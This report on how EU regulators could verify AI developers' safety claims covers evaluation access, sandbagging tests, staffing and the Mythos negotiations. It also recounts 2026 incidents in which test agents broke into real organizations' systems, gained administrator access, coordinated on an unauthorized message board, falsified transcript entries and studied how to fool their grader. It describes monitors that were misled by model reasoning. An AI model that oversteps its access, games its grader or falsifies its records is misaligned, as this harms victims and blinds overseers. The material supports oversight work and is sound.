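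- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, which matters in practice because repeating the Astra comparison for one model at 10,000 tokens per task would produce about 542 million tokens. Assuming 100 tokens per second per connection, that would take about 63 days through one connection and 15 hours through a hundred.

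The Commission may require the developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could learn which claim the officials doubted, or train its next model on their questions. But access logs also help detect theft, so officials who work with a model's weights while logging is off need their own reliable records. They also need a full record of the test if they want to use the result against the developer, which is entitled to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

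Even with the logs disabled, a developer could set up a separate copy of the model for the Commission, with different safeguards or weights from the one customers use. Officials could check for this by sending some of the same questions through an ordinary customer account, or by using their access to the hosting infrastructure to compare the weights.

It is less clear whether Article 92 covers old versions of a model. The regulation gives the Commission access to all the elements it needs of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which could include a retired checkpoint that the developer still has. If the developer has deleted that checkpoint, the AI Office can test only the current version.

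### How much access a test needs

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Someone checking a HealthBench score needs only a grader and black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the public product and see its outputs. Black-box access is a poor basis for checking claims about dangerous abilities, because when the product refuses to answer, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer.

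To check whether the model has the ability, testers need a version without the classifiers and preferably with little training to refuse. To check claims about deception, they also need the model's reasoning, but companies may not show it to customers, and it may be incomplete.

Access to a model's weights, often called white-box access, allows tests that interfaces normally don't. Testers can briefly train the model on correct answers. If its score on similar questions jumps after a handful of examples, it may have been underperforming on purpose (sandbagging), though testers must rule out that the examples taught it the skill. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it treats the task as a test. Neither method is conclusive, but both offer evidence about sandbagging that transcripts can't.

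To check some claims, officials need access to the company more than to the model. For example, to check whether the safeguards ran on every path users could take to a model, an official would look at the hosting infrastructure and its settings. Even unlimited access to the weights of Mythos Preview wouldn't have revealed that one access path lacked biological classifiers.

Deep access increases the risk of theft, because a public body may protect a copy of the weights less well than the developer does. Officials can reduce this risk by working on the developer's machines, but then they depend on the developer to set up those machines honestly. The sealed enclave that Schnabl and colleagues built is an alternative for checking claims that need only a score. It wouldn't suit an investigation of sandbagging, because testers there have to follow up unexpected answers.

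Lack of time can limit an evaluation as much as the type of access, as it did when Apollo Research tested Astra. The implementing regulation lets the Commission set the conditions of access but doesn't state how long an evaluation may last. The AI Office could ask for several months if it had enough staff to use the time.

### Who would do the testing

A few dozen staff do this work. The evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two counts may cover different dates or posts.

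The AI Office has struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written soon after the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, reported that at least two of the office's staff had moved to the UK's AISI that year. AISI started with 100 million pounds, more than double the AI Office's 46.5 million euros. By August 2026 the Commission was recruiting more staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose work includes model testing, as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission. The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts.

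The AI Office also buys expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth 9.08 million euros in six lots, five of which cover specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks.

The nonprofit research group FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Over three years the consortium will build risk models and evaluation tools, try to break models' safeguards and assess leading models for the AI Office. It will also brief the Commission on new elicitation techniques, which should help officials judge whether a developer's methods were out of date. Technopolis Group announces similar work on sociotechnical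 risks in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

These contracts seem better suited to new tests than to exact reruns. A consortium with its own biological benchmark can measure how dangerous a model is, and a result far above the developer's would be a reason to examine the developer's test. But the two benchmarks would contain different questions, so a gap between the scores couldn't show that the developer had misreported its score. To check that, the AI Office would need the developer's questions, code and grader.

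The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through procurement or directly from the scientific panel. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with a developer, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they see confidential and maintain adequate security throughout the appointment. The developer can object, giving reasons, and the Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt.

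The rule doesn't automatically exclude experts who have worked for a developer, but it could rule out some of the most experienced. The organizations that know how to test leading models learned mainly by testing them with the developers' cooperation. Apollo Research, for instance, would have to disclose any recent contract with OpenAI before testing Astra for the Commission. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The Commission would have few candidates if it read the rule strictly, but the developer could attack the result as biased if it read the rule loosely.

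The AI Office is working separately on standards for the outside evaluators whom developers use. In July 2026, it and experts from 19 organizations discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores could help an official decide how much weight to give an outside test quoted in a safety report, and therefore which claims to retest first.

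### The wait for Claude Mythos

The EU's attempt to test Anthropic's Mythos models shows how long access can take when a regulator has to negotiate for it. Anthropic previewed the first version in April 2026 and gave access only to vetted institutions, because the model is so good at finding security flaws. The UK's AISI tested it early. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic without obtaining access, while OpenAI offered its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, avoided saying whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos.

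In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. On 1 June the Commission said it had held productive meetings about possible future access, according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*. Months of argument over the type and scope of access followed, complicated by the White House temporarily restricting foreign access to Mythos. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

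For most of that time the Commission couldn't order Anthropic to cooperate, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. Access came about five weeks later, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company, not an order. The prospect of an order may have helped, but there is no public evidence either way.

ENISA's tests are also of limited use for checking Anthropic's latest safety report. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and doesn't enforce the AI Act, so the AI Office would need ENISA's findings, or its own access to the model, before it could act. Anthropic didn't give ENISA the newer Mythos 5.1, and didn't give it to the UK's AISI before release either. A result for Mythos 5 can't confirm or refute a number in the Mythos 5.1 card, because a changed model may behave differently.

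Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Officials on site could watch a test as it ran and copy the logs before anyone deleted them, so they would have less need to reconstruct the test later. The AI Office would have to recruit those teams from the same small pool of specialists.

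## What retained logs showed in the agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Neither company recognized the break-ins as they happened, so staff had to reconstruct them from stored logs. A regulator who doubts an old safety report would face a similar task, made harder because the logs belong to the company under scrutiny.

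### Anthropic's search of its stored runs

Anthropic began searching its test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

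In all six runs, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A safety report describing these tests as cut off from the internet would have been wrong without anyone at Anthropic knowing. The evidence went unnoticed in the logs for about three months. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

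The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the activity, so without the logs the incidents might never have been discovered. Anthropic generally stores the records of its benchmark runs, although no law expressly requires it to. If it had deleted them after two months, the evidence from April would have been lost.

A random sample would probably have missed all six runs. An official who read 299 logs, enough to expose an error that affects 1 percent of them, would have had about a 1.3 percent chance of picking one of the six. For a 95 percent chance, the official would need n logs, where

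1 − (1 − n/141,006)^6 = 0.95

This gives about 55,400 logs. The simpler formula used for the Astra transcripts gives about 70,400, which is too high for a sample this large. Finding one run would not mean finding every incident, because four of the six runs hit the same company and the other two incidents involved one run each. For a 95 percent chance of finding all three incidents, the official would have to read about 137,000 logs, nearly the whole archive.

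Anthropic did better because it knew what to look for. Software can search a model's log for signs that it reached the open internet, such as public web addresses, but a grader that marks harmful answers as harmless leaves no such obvious trace.

The July search still missed an incident. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that it had overlooked. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. The log of the break-in was therefore already in Anthropic's archive when it released Opus 4.6 and published the model's system card in February. No sample from the 141,006 runs could have revealed this incident, because its log wasn't among them.

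Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding known cases is a useful test of a search, though a fairly easy one when its designers already know what the cases look like. The scan would have missed misbehavior that left no sign of internet access. The four incidents also exclude one that the UK's AISI reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

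### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this as what they believed. In September it withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed.

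Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments on the model as well as reading the logs. It showed each result from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether the result came from a real system. The copies judged that 79 percent did. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized evidence that a system was real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

In another experiment, staff restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the transcript just before it committed to the attack and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without the added evidence. It abandoned that route only when told outright that a system was on the public internet. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless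 and interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

The July post alone gave readers little reason to doubt an explanation that Anthropic withdrew within weeks. The transcript could have given them reason to doubt it, and access to the model could have let them test it, which is a strong argument for keeping checkpoints as well as logs. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis.

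Anthropic also tested whether its own monitoring would have caught the incidents. An AI monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. But in another incident, involving an internal research model, the monitor noticed the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning. A regulator that uses AI to read logs should therefore have it read them both with and without the reasoning.

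Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says the safeguards on its released models would have added a layer of defense. But it admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

### What OpenAI let outsiders read

OpenAI let outsiders examine its logs of the Hugging Face attack. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

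OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. It also gave them the contents of an unauthorized message board, where agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers estimated from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

At first the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI used a simpler rule, selecting agents whose logs mentioned the board, and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. To check whether the collection was complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their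 collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

An official could use this method, for instance by checking randomly chosen entries in a computing cluster's job list against the run logs. It works best when the two records come from different sources. OpenAI supplied both here, so the check couldn't detect anything missing from both.

Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so the researchers believed the full set held only a bit over 90 percent of what agents did on the board. None recorded when each action happened, so the researchers had to estimate this. More seriously, agents had falsified some entries in at least 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the total. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The researchers found only small, obvious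 trials of the falsification, but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Hashing wouldn't have exposed these entries, but it would have helped with the message board. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but couldn't be certain. If OpenAI had deposited a hash of the board with a third party every evening, the researchers could have checked.

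The volume of text was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million. The researchers therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

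They also couldn't question the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments like those Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The researchers state that, apart from what they mention in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings. A reader commenting on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to OpenAI's terms and called for access like that given to the US agency that investigates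 transport accidents.

Anthropic's later agreement with METR looks more generous. It runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

### Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's account

Hugging Face had its own logs, which OpenAI didn't control. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems, but staff didn't yet connect that activity with Hugging Face.

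The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Comparing the two companies' records linked the events within a day. The transcripts also support Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

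A victim's logs give less evidence of motive than the agents' reasoning does. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits OpenAI's explanation that the models were only trying to solve their test. But METR and Redwood, which could read the agents' reasoning, reached a more specific conclusion.

According to OpenAI's report, the agents attacked because they inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR and Redwood think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. An AI model classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, labelling 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely,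 and the two motives overlap. The difference still matters for safety reports, because if a model studies how to fool its grader, any score that depends on such a grader becomes less trustworthy.

According to both reports, the internal research model did most of the work. METR and Redwood put GPT-5.6 Sol's share at about 5 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the investigations had been separate, because OpenAI supplied the outside researchers' data and drew partly on their work. The outside researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

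They also weren't asked to assess how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings, so on that subject the public has only the company's account. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were communicating in this way. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI found a serious compromise of its own systems and took the affected service offline. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

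Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp in early July how significant the message board was, that the attack didn't affect customer data, and that the agents ran without the safeguards used in its public products. It also had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings.

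OpenAI's staff had looked at the relevant activity, so the most useful evidence would be records of their decisions, including who judged on 27 June that the test could continue and why. An outsider who asked only for run logs would not get these records.

### From event to discovery

| Event | When it happened | When the company recognized it | What prompted the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January 2026 | August 2026 | Assembling transcripts for METR |
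| The earliest incidents in Anthropic's July post | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | An internal alert and a comparison with Hugging Face's records |

Reporting deadlines that run from discovery, such as California's 15 days, don't shorten these delays, because the deadline never starts if a company never reads the log. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. That would help with incidents a company has already noticed, but not with ones like the January attack, which nobody had noticed.

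Virkkunen complained in November that the companies' incident reports were incomplete, but the companies may not have hidden anything, as Anthropic's first count shows. If the Commission had asked in early August how many incidents Anthropic's search had found, Anthropic could honestly have answered three, although the archive contained a fourth. To judge that answer, the Commission would have needed to know which transcripts Anthropic had searched and which it had left out.

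The Commission would have learned more from OpenAI by asking for every alert about agents under test since May, and what staff decided to do about each one, than by asking about confirmed break-ins. Before 20 July, the company could have answered that it knew of no attack on Hugging Face, although its staff had been dealing with related warnings for weeks.
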